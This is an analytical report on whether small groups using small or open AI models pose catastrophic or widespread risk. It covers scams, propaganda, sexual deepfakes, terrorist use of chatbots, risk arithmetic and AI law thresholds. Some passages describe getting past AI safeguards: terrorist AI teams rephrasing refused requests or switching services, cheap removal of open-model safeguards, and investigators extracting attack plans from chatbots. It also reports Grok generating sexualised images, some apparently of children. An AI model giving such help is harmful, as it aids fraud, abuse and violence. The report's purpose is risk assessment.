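*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates what it would take to repeat well-known scams and propaganda campaigns with AI models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, who works at the American research organisation RAND, first measured how quickly capable models were shrinking. He collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. For each date, he calculated the 25th percentile of size among the models that had beaten a given average by then. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year, and the memory needed fell with it.

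Some of this fall may not reflect better models. If hobbyists upload hundreds of modified copies of one good small model, the smallest quarter shifts downwards without any progress. Puri also concedes that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. The data are also old, because Hugging Face stopped updating the leaderboard in early 2025, when the best model on it averaged only 52%.

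Puri then rebuilt four campaigns from historical cases:

| Campaign | Historical case | Simulated output |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti, a technology company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Propaganda | Automated Twitter accounts around Britain's EU referendum | About 65,000 posts from 13,000 accounts in two weeks |
| Sexual images | DeepNude, a 2019 program that "undressed" photographs of women | About 100,000 images over one to three months |
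| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate a relative in distress | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |

For each campaign he added up the work and divided it by the time available:

computing speed needed = operations for all texts, images and recordings ÷ duration

He measured the operations on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. He repeated the calculation with different message lengths, model sizes and durations, and multiplied the highest estimates by ten to cover anything he had left out. Ten V100s would still have been enough for every campaign, and together they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

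Generating the propaganda campaign's 65,000 posts would take little computing power. At 75 tokens each, they come to about 4.9 million tokens, which a gaming card could generate in about 27 hours at 50 tokens a second.

Puri also compared the campaigns with five legitimate uses of AI, and claims that all five need more computing than any of the campaigns. His own figures don't support this. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so writing the posts with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^16 operations. The legitimate uses fall on both sides of that:

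| Legitimate use | Puri's estimate (operations) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for a day | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a system that recommends adverts | 10^18 to 10^19 |

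His conclusion still holds after the correction, because a limit on computing low enough to stop the propaganda would also stop a good deal of ordinary business and research.

Puri admits that nobody has fully proven that models this small do the job well enough. This is now a safer assumption for text, since small models have improved a lot since he collected his data. A bigger limitation is that the simulations assume attackers already have some of the hardest things to get. The email fraud starts after the attacker has taken over company accounts, and the propaganda campaign leaves out the work of creating 13,000 Twitter accounts. The original fraudsters and propagandists also managed without today's language models. The study shows that computing is no obstacle to such campaigns, but it doesn't show how much more often they would succeed with AI.

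### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

Image abuse is the harm most clearly linked to small models on ordinary hardware. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many had descriptions that indicated a sexual purpose. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times.

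The makers of these models mostly use a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power, because it trains a small add-on file and leaves the original image model unchanged. Making an add-on can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

Most of the files were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, although they broke the site's rules. Civitai banned models of real people altogether in May 2025, after pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported that users then moved thousands of these models to Hugging Face.

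The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery and has it taken down, keeps the best running count of such imagery generated by AI. Its analysts confirmed 6,310 realistic AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025 (The Free Press Journal, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). They also found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before (Irish Examiner, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). The most severe legal category accounted for 65% of the AI videos, compared with 43% of other videos (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

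These are counts of what analysts found, and they can fluctuate. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 AI images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. AI material is also still a small part of the problem. In 2025 the charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds, of which only 491 contained realistic AI material, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

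The images often show real, recognisable children, so even a small number can do serious harm. In the first half of 2026, 420 children in Britain reported sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

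The recent figures don't separate open models from closed ones. In 2023, the foundation reported that offenders favoured open image models, which they could run offline without anyone seeing their requests. Large developers' services can also produce such material. At the end of December 2025, xAI made it easy for users of the social network X to alter photographs with its chatbot, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the next eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center counted images of people in revealing clothing as sexualised, so its estimate is not comparable with the foundation's count of illegal images. Still, one company's mistake may have produced as much in days as thousands of hobbyists do in months. xAI restricted the feature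 within weeks, but nobody can do that to a model on someone's home computer.

### Fraud and voice cloning

Fraud causes the largest measured losses. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. If AI had caused just 6% of this, it would have added about $1 billion. Nobody knows the true share, and the usual statistics are little help in estimating it. Puri cites a survey by McAfee, which sells security software, in which 25% of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Because the survey counts people who only know a victim, one victim with twenty friends could account for 21 of those answers.

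He also cites FBI figures for scams in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier and asks a company for a payment. Reported losses were $2.9 billion in 2023 and about $2.8 billion in 2024, when models were better and cheaper. Reported losses therefore didn't surge as models improved, though AI may still have contributed substantially if companies became more careful at the same time.

In experiments, though, AI models are very good at deceiving people. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent fraudulent emails to about 100 volunteers. Of those who got emails that AI had researched and written for them personally, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary mass email. The AI emails came from closed models, including Claude 3.5. Puri points out that open models with about 32 billion parameters or fewer have since overtaken Claude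 3.5 in public ratings of chatbot answers. Those open models can probably write equally good fraudulent emails, although the ratings don't measure deception.

Voice and face generators can be far smaller. One voice model in the studies that Puri cites had fewer than 10 million parameters. People in those studies recognised fake voices and faces only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

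Besides a convincing voice, a fraudster needs a way to reach the victim and an account for receiving the money that the bank won't freeze, and a gang usually needs helpers to move the money on. If those helpers can handle $1 million a month, sending ten times as many messages won't let the gang keep more than that. This explains why fraud has not grown in line with the number of messages a laptop can write, though AI could raise the limit by helping to forge the documents for opening accounts.

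### Persuasion and the missing flood

Small models are also nearly as good at political persuasion as large ones. In a study published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested them on about 26,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the advantage soon levelled off. The best closed models barely beat models with a tenth as many parameters or fewer. Most of the advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which many smaller models could already do. Puri notes that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters did better than the human comparison group.

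Hackenburg's team later tested whole conversations between 19 models and almost 77,000 people in Britain. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect. It made an open model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The more persuasive models tended to make more false claims.

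In both experiments, people had agreed to read the messages or talk to the model, whereas a propagandist first has to get strangers to pay attention. This may be why the flood of AI disinformation many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not arrive in the form they expected. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on marginal risk described earlier, and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

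Meta had an interest in reporting a low number and could count only what its fact-checkers noticed. All this evidence also predates the much more realistic video generators of 2025 and 2026, so it gives little reason to be confident about the next elections. But distribution still limits what propaganda can achieve. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, points out that most extremist propaganda fails, and that the groups behind it lack the AI expertise to get past the systems social networks use to find it.

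Puri objects that scale and impact are different, since the Twitter accounts around the British referendum posted only about 65,000 messages and may have influenced a major political event. But those messages were less than 1% of the roughly ten million tweets on the subject that the researchers who found the accounts had collected, and nobody has shown that they changed the result.

A few targeted, well-timed fakes may be more dangerous than a large number of untargeted ones. In January 2024, a political consultant paid $150 for a fake recording of President Biden telling people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary, then had it played to thousands of them by phone. The voice came from a commercial service, but a home computer could produce a similar one today.

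### Help with conventional violence

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI is *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. It draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, one of whose two main factions is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described using AI to plan attacks, repair weapons, improve explosives and review what had gone wrong.

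Foreign Islamic State operatives trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025 and supplied laptops. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that both factions set up AI teams of five to twenty members. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up to these teams. When an AI service refused to answer, the teams rephrased the request, asked their trainers or tried another service.

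Boko Haram used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Some of the companies behind these products also publish model weights, but the former members described paid subscriptions and blocked accounts, not models running on their own machines. Boko Haram is far too large to count as a small group here, but its AI teams were small, and an ordinary criminal cell could afford the same tools.

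Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and with attacks that needed fewer fighters. Juelich did not measure these gains and does not claim that AI made any otherwise impossible attack possible. An armed group may also get better at making bombs through practice. Most of the AI use she describes dates from 2024, and the companies say their safeguards have improved since.

Individual attackers have used closed services as well. CSIS reports that Indian investigators say the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* adds two cases involving ChatGPT, a 2025 car bombing in Las Vegas and a 2026 school shooting in Canada. Extremists share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to researchers quoted by DW. In hacking, the lack of cases involving self-hosted models may just mean that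 nobody can see them. But police who seize an attacker's laptop would find a downloaded model, so the absence of such models from these physical attacks is somewhat better evidence that few attackers use them.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help. These involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause those deaths. The organisation also tested how 27 models responded to requests for help with terrorism, and concluded that the divide between safer and less safe models was not between closed and open ones. The safest included Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. The results for open models apply only while their safeguards are still in place.

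Ryan Brobst argues in his Breaking Defense article that knowledge and planning largely explain why some attacks kill far more people than others. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, while the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed five by his count. But the Oklahoma City bombers got their knowledge from the army, printed manuals and a novel. Conventional attacks can therefore pass California's threshold of 50 deaths without any AI, so the risk a model adds depends on how many more attackers would reach that threshold with its help.

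CSIS expects less skilled attackers to improve only modestly, because planning advice doesn't stop panic or inexperience from ruining an attack. Guns and several types of bomb already account for more than 80% of terrorist attacks, and groups have little reason to abandon methods that work. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups with close local ties also have a reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because it could lose them the recruits and money they get from their communities. Lone attackers don't have this restraint.

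### Do small harms add up?

Some of these harms add up across many small groups, but the total usually grows more slowly than the number of attempts. Suppose cheap voice cloning raises the number of scam calls from one million to ten million, and people become so wary that the success rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. Ten times as many calls would then produce twice as many victims, 20,000 instead of 10,000. Everyone else would also trust phone calls less.

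The supply of models no longer limits anyone, since a fraudster needs only one. The remaining limits on the damage are how many people want to cause harm, whether they can reach victims, and how often they get caught. These limits are weakest for fake sexual images. Many people want them, a schoolchild can send one to the whole class without relying on a platform, and the picture hurts the victim even if everyone knows it is fake. Hobbyists and abusers with small models may well cause as much of this harm as large developers' services.

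Small groups and large companies are often involved in the same fraud. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. A fraudster may write such an advert with a small model, but needs a platform to show it to millions of people. Adding the harm from small groups to the harm from platforms would therefore count the same loss twice.

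Large companies have a clearer lead in political influence, because they already have an audience. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. One employee could reach X's users this way without creating fake accounts, while a small group with an equally persuasive model would have to build an audience first.

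## How do threat models weigh many weak actors against a few strong ones?

Whether a million people with weak models are more dangerous than five companies with strong ones depends on how many of the million want to cause mass harm, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. Most published threat models describe who might misuse a model but don't estimate these quantities. Multiplying rough guesses for the three suggests that the answer depends mainly on whether a weak actor could start something that spreads by itself, such as an epidemic.

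### Who developers have in mind

Large developers' safety policies often define levels of dangerous capability by the kind of person the model could help. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as people with an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers help with new weapons for users such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

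OpenAI's levels for biology and chemistry are similar. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make one without human involvement.

Both companies therefore put many weak actors at the lower level and a few strong ones at the higher level. A model can help beginners by explaining what experts already know, but it has to add to that knowledge to help experts. Fewer people could use the help at the higher level, but each could do more damage. Neither policy gives a way to weigh the number of actors against the damage each could do. In hacking, OpenAI worries about "unilateral actors" even at the Critical level, because a model that can break into well-defended systems by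 itself needs little help from its user.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies. Some are quite specific, such as the start-up Magic's description of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in compute on breaking critical infrastructure. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose model weights anyone can download, have made few disclosures of this kind.

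The choice of attacker can decide whether a model passes a test. If a model completes a step in 2% of its attempts, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − 0.98^*n*

An attacker who tries five times has about a 10% chance of succeeding, and one who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance. A developer that allows the model five attempts is in effect assuming an attacker with little time or money, even if its policy never mentions one.

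Zhang proposes that developers describe their imagined attackers by six attributes before they begin testing:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts | Makes breakthroughs |
| Knowledge of the weapon or target | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | A hundred or more people, with lasting institutional knowledge |
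| Equipment and facilities | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time | Less than a day | More than six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the other five attributes has five, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. A small group with tens of thousands of dollars falls into the lowest two tiers for money, but it could be anywhere on the scales for knowledge and time. Zhang's example is a cell of homegrown extremists who are poor and badly equipped but patient and well informed.

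The taxonomy makes tests easier to compare, but it contains no estimate of how many people fit each profile. It also rates technical skill by what attackers can do themselves, so it puts changing a model's weights in the fourth of five tiers, even though anyone can download the modified model.

### Lower thresholds for open models

Tse and colleagues, whose four tiers of actors appeared earlier, argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A closed service can exclude some customers, whereas published weights are available to every tier. The researchers also want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it after fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release.

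Suppose a closed service blocks 90% of misuse attempts. If the developer publishes the model's weights, ten times as many attempts go ahead. To keep the expected harm the same, the developer would have to publish a model that gives each attempt a tenth of the original chance of success. If the closed service blocked only half of the attempts, the published model could give each attempt half the original chance.

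Tse and colleagues don't give a number for how much lower the threshold should be, but recommend an overall judgment about where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can absorb. By this reasoning, a model could be too dangerous for a country with weak hospitals and acceptable for one with strong ones. But a developer cannot publish weights in only one country, so it would have to set the threshold for the least prepared one. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework and publishes leading open models, has accepted a principle that could restrict its own releases, though without a specific threshold the principle doesn't yet commit the company to much.

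### The arithmetic

The number of catastrophes to expect in a year is a product:

expected catastrophes = number of actors × share who intend mass harm × chance that each of those succeeds

For a developer the main worry is an accident or loss of control, so the last two terms collapse into one yearly chance of catastrophe. All the numbers that follow are invented. If five developers each have a 1 in 500 chance a year, then

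5 × 1/500 = 0.01

If a million people use capable open models, 1 in 100,000 of them intends mass harm, and 1 in 1,000 of those succeeds in a given year, then

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

Both groups would cause one catastrophe per century on average. The tie does not survive small changes in the guesses:

| What changes | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' yearly chance | 0.001 | 0.1 |
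| Any one of the three terms for small groups | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Any two of them | 0.0001 | 1 |
| All three | 0.00001 | 10 |

The estimate for small groups ranges from one catastrophe in 100,000 years to ten a year. A tenfold error has the same effect in any term, so the most important terms to check are those that could plausibly be wrong by that much.

The risk depends mostly on how many would-be mass killers can use the model, which is ten in this example, rather than on the total number of users. If another million hobbyists who would never hurt anyone download the model, the number of users doubles and the share with bad intentions halves, but there are still ten would-be killers. Police records and the history of terrorism give some idea of how many such people there are. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of success, because each new model could change it.

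The chance that an AI developer will cause a catastrophe is also a guess. None has caused one so far, but the record is short. If five companies have run advanced models for five years, that is only 25 company-years. Even if each company had an 11% risk of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that time. The models of five years ago were also much weaker, so the early years are poor evidence about the coming year.

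Multiplying by severity changes the comparison again. Here are four invented cases, each with 0.01 catastrophes a year:

| Who causes it | Average deaths per catastrophe | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, through loss of control | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Small groups, always a limited attack | 100 | 1 |
| Small groups, but one success in 1,000 is a pandemic that kills 10 million | About 10,100 | About 101 |
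| Small groups, always an epidemic | 1 million | 10,000 |

In the third case, pandemics make up 0.1% of the successful attacks but 99% of the deaths. A hundredfold increase in bombings would matter less than a small rise in the chance that someone with few resources could start an epidemic. The laboratory trial with beginners bears directly on this chance, so it is more useful for the comparison than any count of downloads or users.

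*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* breaks the danger down in much the same way. It considers whether more wars outside the great powers would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and separately rates the effect on how often attacks are attempted, how often they succeed and how severe they are. The ratings are verbal, and the best-supported finding is that a higher success rate is "likely or probable". The findings on attempts and severity are less certain. The paper adds that the true effect could be much larger or smaller than these ratings suggest, especially for biological attacks.

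### The vulnerable world

The best-known version of the fear of many weak actors is Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which both help and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

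Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. In the 1930s, scientists did not know how hard a bomb would be to build, and it turned out to require materials that only a large industrial effort could produce. If household materials had been enough, no government could have kept them from everyone, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, followed by others.

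The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually reach a point where the devastation of civilisation is extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation Bostrom means at least the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of the world economy for over a decade. He describes three features of the present world that make it vulnerable:

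- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- countries cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate;
- people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes dangers from both weak and strong actors, without ranking the weak above the strong. If people could build nuclear bombs at home, individuals would be the danger. Other technologies would tempt powerful states to strike first, or let millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster. Stopping every individual would require extremely effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone, while stopping states would require some form of global government. Bostrom acknowledges that both remedies could make tyranny easier,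 which people also fear from a developer with exclusive control of the best AI systems.

His argument depends on a technology that is both devastating and easy to use. Making biological weapons still requires materials and laboratory skill that a bomb made of glass and a battery would not require.

### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos turned the same worry into a formula in a 2019 paper on biotechnology and how long technical civilisations last. He was trying to explain why nobody has detected other civilisations in space. Let *E* be the number of people who could end a civilisation and *P* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Then

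chance of surviving *y* years = (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

average survival time ≈ 1 ÷ (*E* × *P*)

The median survival time, by which half of such civilisations would have ended, is about 0.69 ÷ (*E* × *P*). In the invented example above, *E* is a million and *P* is 1/100,000 × 1/1,000, or one in 100 million. If each success ended civilisation, the average survival time would be 100 years and the median 69. After ten medians, or about 690 years, one civilisation in 1,024 would be left.

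Sotos estimated *E* from the number of people publishing biological research and found a median of decades to centuries, even with optimistic guesses for *P*. Under the formula, even very rare malice matters when enough people hold a lethal technology. If *P* is one in a billion, a million people with the technology still produce one disaster per thousand years.

The model's simplifications mostly make it too pessimistic. In the model, *E* and *P* never change, nobody learns from a near miss, and no attack is survivable. There is also no good way to measure *P*, because biotechnology has never been used to end a civilisation.

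Airline pilots offer a distant comparison, because each of them has the means to kill a large number of people. Investigators have attributed about five airliner crashes since 1994 to deliberate action by a pilot, though some governments and colleagues dispute the findings. With an average of perhaps 200,000 pilots over 30 years, that is roughly one deliberate crash a year for every 1.2 million pilots. If a million people could end civilisation and did so at the same rate, the median survival time would be about ten months. Most of the pilots who crashed probably wanted to kill themselves, though, and very few would have chosen to kill everyone. But airlines also screen their pilots and usually put two in the cockpit, while people who download a model face no similar safeguards.

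### People who tried

Bostrom and Sotos write about technologies that people may have in the future, so historical evidence cannot refute their arguments. It does show that most people who intended to cause mass harm had little success with the means available to them.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, is the most important case because it had almost everything else, including thousands of members, great wealth and several years to prepare. It would reach the highest tier for organisation, money and time on Zhang's scales. It began working on biological weapons around 1990 and made perhaps ten unsuccessful attempts to use them. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo, but used a harmless vaccine strain.

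The cult had more success with nerve gas, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. Its leaders hurried the subway attack the next year because they expected a police raid. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned former members for a 2011 study, concluded that chemical weapons had been more accessible to the cult than biological ones.

Ten failures are too few to show that biological attacks are nearly impossible. Even if the attempts had been independent, a 26% chance of success would have produced ten failures about one time in twenty. The same people repeated some of the same mistakes, so the attempts were not independent and the failures are even weaker evidence. The record fits the invented 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but it also fits chances a hundred times higher or lower.

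Smaller groups have tried too. In 1972, two college students in Chicago planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the world with a chosen few. They had bacterial cultures and had begun recruiting, but recruits went to the police. Before 2001, al-Qaeda had a trained biologist working on anthrax in Afghanistan, and the American invasion ended the project. Over the next two decades, terrorists experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. Al-Qaeda's attacks on September 11, 2001, which used hijacked aircraft, killed nearly 3,000 people and cost under half a million dollars.

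AI may mostly help terrorists with the bombings and shootings they already carry out, and CSIS expects its effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But a model might have prevented several of the past failures. Someone at Aum could have learned that its anthrax strain was harmless, and the Chicago students might have needed fewer recruits if software had done some of their work. Homeland Security Newswire recalls that false claims about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States into Iraq, but it takes the present warnings more seriously, partly because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians.

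*Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by the researcher who interviewed former Boko Haram members, also reports that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. None of these cases has reached the catastrophic level that experts warn about, but the article argues that small improvements can build up into new abilities. The former Boko Haram members said AI played an important part in learning how to turn drones into weapons.

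### Intent and ability

The formula multiplies averages, so it can be badly wrong when the people who want to cause harm differ from those who are able to. Suppose 10,000 of the million users are experts with a 10% chance of success, and everyone else has no chance. The average chance of success is still 1 in 1,000. If experts are as likely as others to want mass harm, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01, as before. If they are ten times less likely to want it, perhaps because they have careers and colleagues, the expected number falls to 0.001.

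This is a good reason to think the simple formula overstates today's risk, but it also makes new models more worrying. If a model gave non-experts even a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.001 to about 0.1, because the people with the intent would then have some ability. A model that made experts a little better would have far less effect.

Some people have both the ability and the intent to carry out an attack without AI, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters apparently did. A committed group can also recruit or train an expert, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

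### Attackers who share a model

Sotos assumes that each person's outcome is independent of everyone else's. But the outcomes of people who use the same few models are correlated, because a model that cannot help one of them with a difficult step probably cannot help the others either.

Suppose ten would-be attackers have no chance of success in most years, but each year there is a 1% chance that a new model release gives each of them a 10% chance. The expected number of catastrophes per year is again 0.01, but the chance of at least one is only about 0.65%, compared with almost 1% if the ten had independent chances of 1 in 1,000. If at least one attack succeeds, there is about a 40% chance that another succeeds in the same year. With independent attackers, that chance would be under 0.5%.

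Shared models thus make a decade without an attack more likely, but they also make it weaker evidence of safety, since it may mean only that no model has yet crossed the threshold. A cluster of attacks would be harder to survive than the same number spread over a century, because hospitals and investigators would have to deal with them all at once. Developers may also fail at the same time, since they use similar training methods and copy them from each other.

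### Moving defences

Assuming a fixed chance of success leaves out what defenders do. Software companies repair flaws, DNA suppliers can screen customers' orders, and hospitals can prepare for outbreaks. If better models tripled an attacker's chance each year and better defences halved it, the chance would grow by half each year and reach about 7.6 times its original level after five years. If defences instead cut it to a third each year, it would stay the same.

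Tse and colleagues argue that open models can strengthen defences because more people can study and adapt them. The effect on overall risk depends on whether these defences spread faster than improved models reach attackers. As with security patches, defences seem more likely to arrive in time for software that updates itself than for hospitals. Defences also differ in whether they reduce risks from small groups or from large developers. Screening DNA orders hinders small groups but would do little about an AI system that has escaped inside a developer's data centre.

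### Invented numbers

Many readers will object to weighing these threats at all. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article named after estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, warns against assumptions and mathematics that produce "seemingly precise" claims. Its two writers, who made their careers criticising environmental alarmism, want people to examine the actual paths to disaster, and expect new risks to resemble old ones more than either the alarmed or their critics admit.

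*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper problem. Analysts can't give an event a probability until they think of it, and they may not have thought of the most harmful things AI could do. They also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios, and combining this process with numerical estimates.

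Both criticisms apply to the example above. The two 1% figures match because the inputs were chosen to make them match, and anyone could choose others. The formula also covers only attacks and accidents that someone has already imagined. Comparing the risks in words has the same problems, because someone who calls small groups "a greater risk" than large developers is making the same comparison without showing the numbers. The arithmetic is most useful for finding out which fact would change the answer, and least useful for producing a probability to quote.

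### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In October 2026, a group of researchers including Stephen Casper used a scenario-based approach in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what led to it. The paper examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. It counts an attack as major if it passes the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage in California's law. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

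Casper expects the first such attack to involve either an open model or a closed one with poor safeguards. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he said that the combined safeguards of a closed service can be very secure, though not perfect. He estimates that removing an open model's safeguards or strengthening its harmful abilities costs at most a few thousand dollars. He also says that people can already find 15,000 uncensored models on Hugging Face, about twice the number he gave in late 2025.

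He is most confident about hacking. If open models stay about six months behind, one with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol should appear around Christmas 2026. He thinks models not much stronger than these could be enough for large attacks on important infrastructure. He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks because there is less open research, though he mentions attackers in India who asked models about poisons such as ricin. Overall, he sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

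The forecast about open and poorly protected models covers everything except closed models with good safeguards, so it is less bold than it sounds. It would also come true if the attacker used a careless large developer's service, which would be little evidence against open weights. Good safeguards may be rarer than Casper's account suggests. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that its investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Because the pre-mortem is about terrorism, even a mass-casualty accident caused by a developer would not count for or against it.

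## Which rules and safeguards reach small groups?

The main laws on advanced AI target developers based on how much computing they use or how much they earn, so these laws require almost nothing of small groups. Governments can still influence what small groups do, mostly through the companies that publish model weights, host files, rent out chips or sell synthetic DNA. They can also prosecute people who cause harm and help likely victims defend themselves.

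### Where the legal lines are

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

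California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the three states' definitions materially identical. The table's costs assume the same chips as before, rented at $3 an hour each.

| Rule | Line (operations) | Cost of that much computing | Main duties above the line |
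|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | $210,000 | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | $21 million | Risk testing, incident reports, protection against theft |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $210 million | A public report on each model, incident reports within 15 days; large companies also publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | $210 million | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours |
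| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | $210 million | Similar to New York's, plus yearly outside audits of large companies from 2028 |

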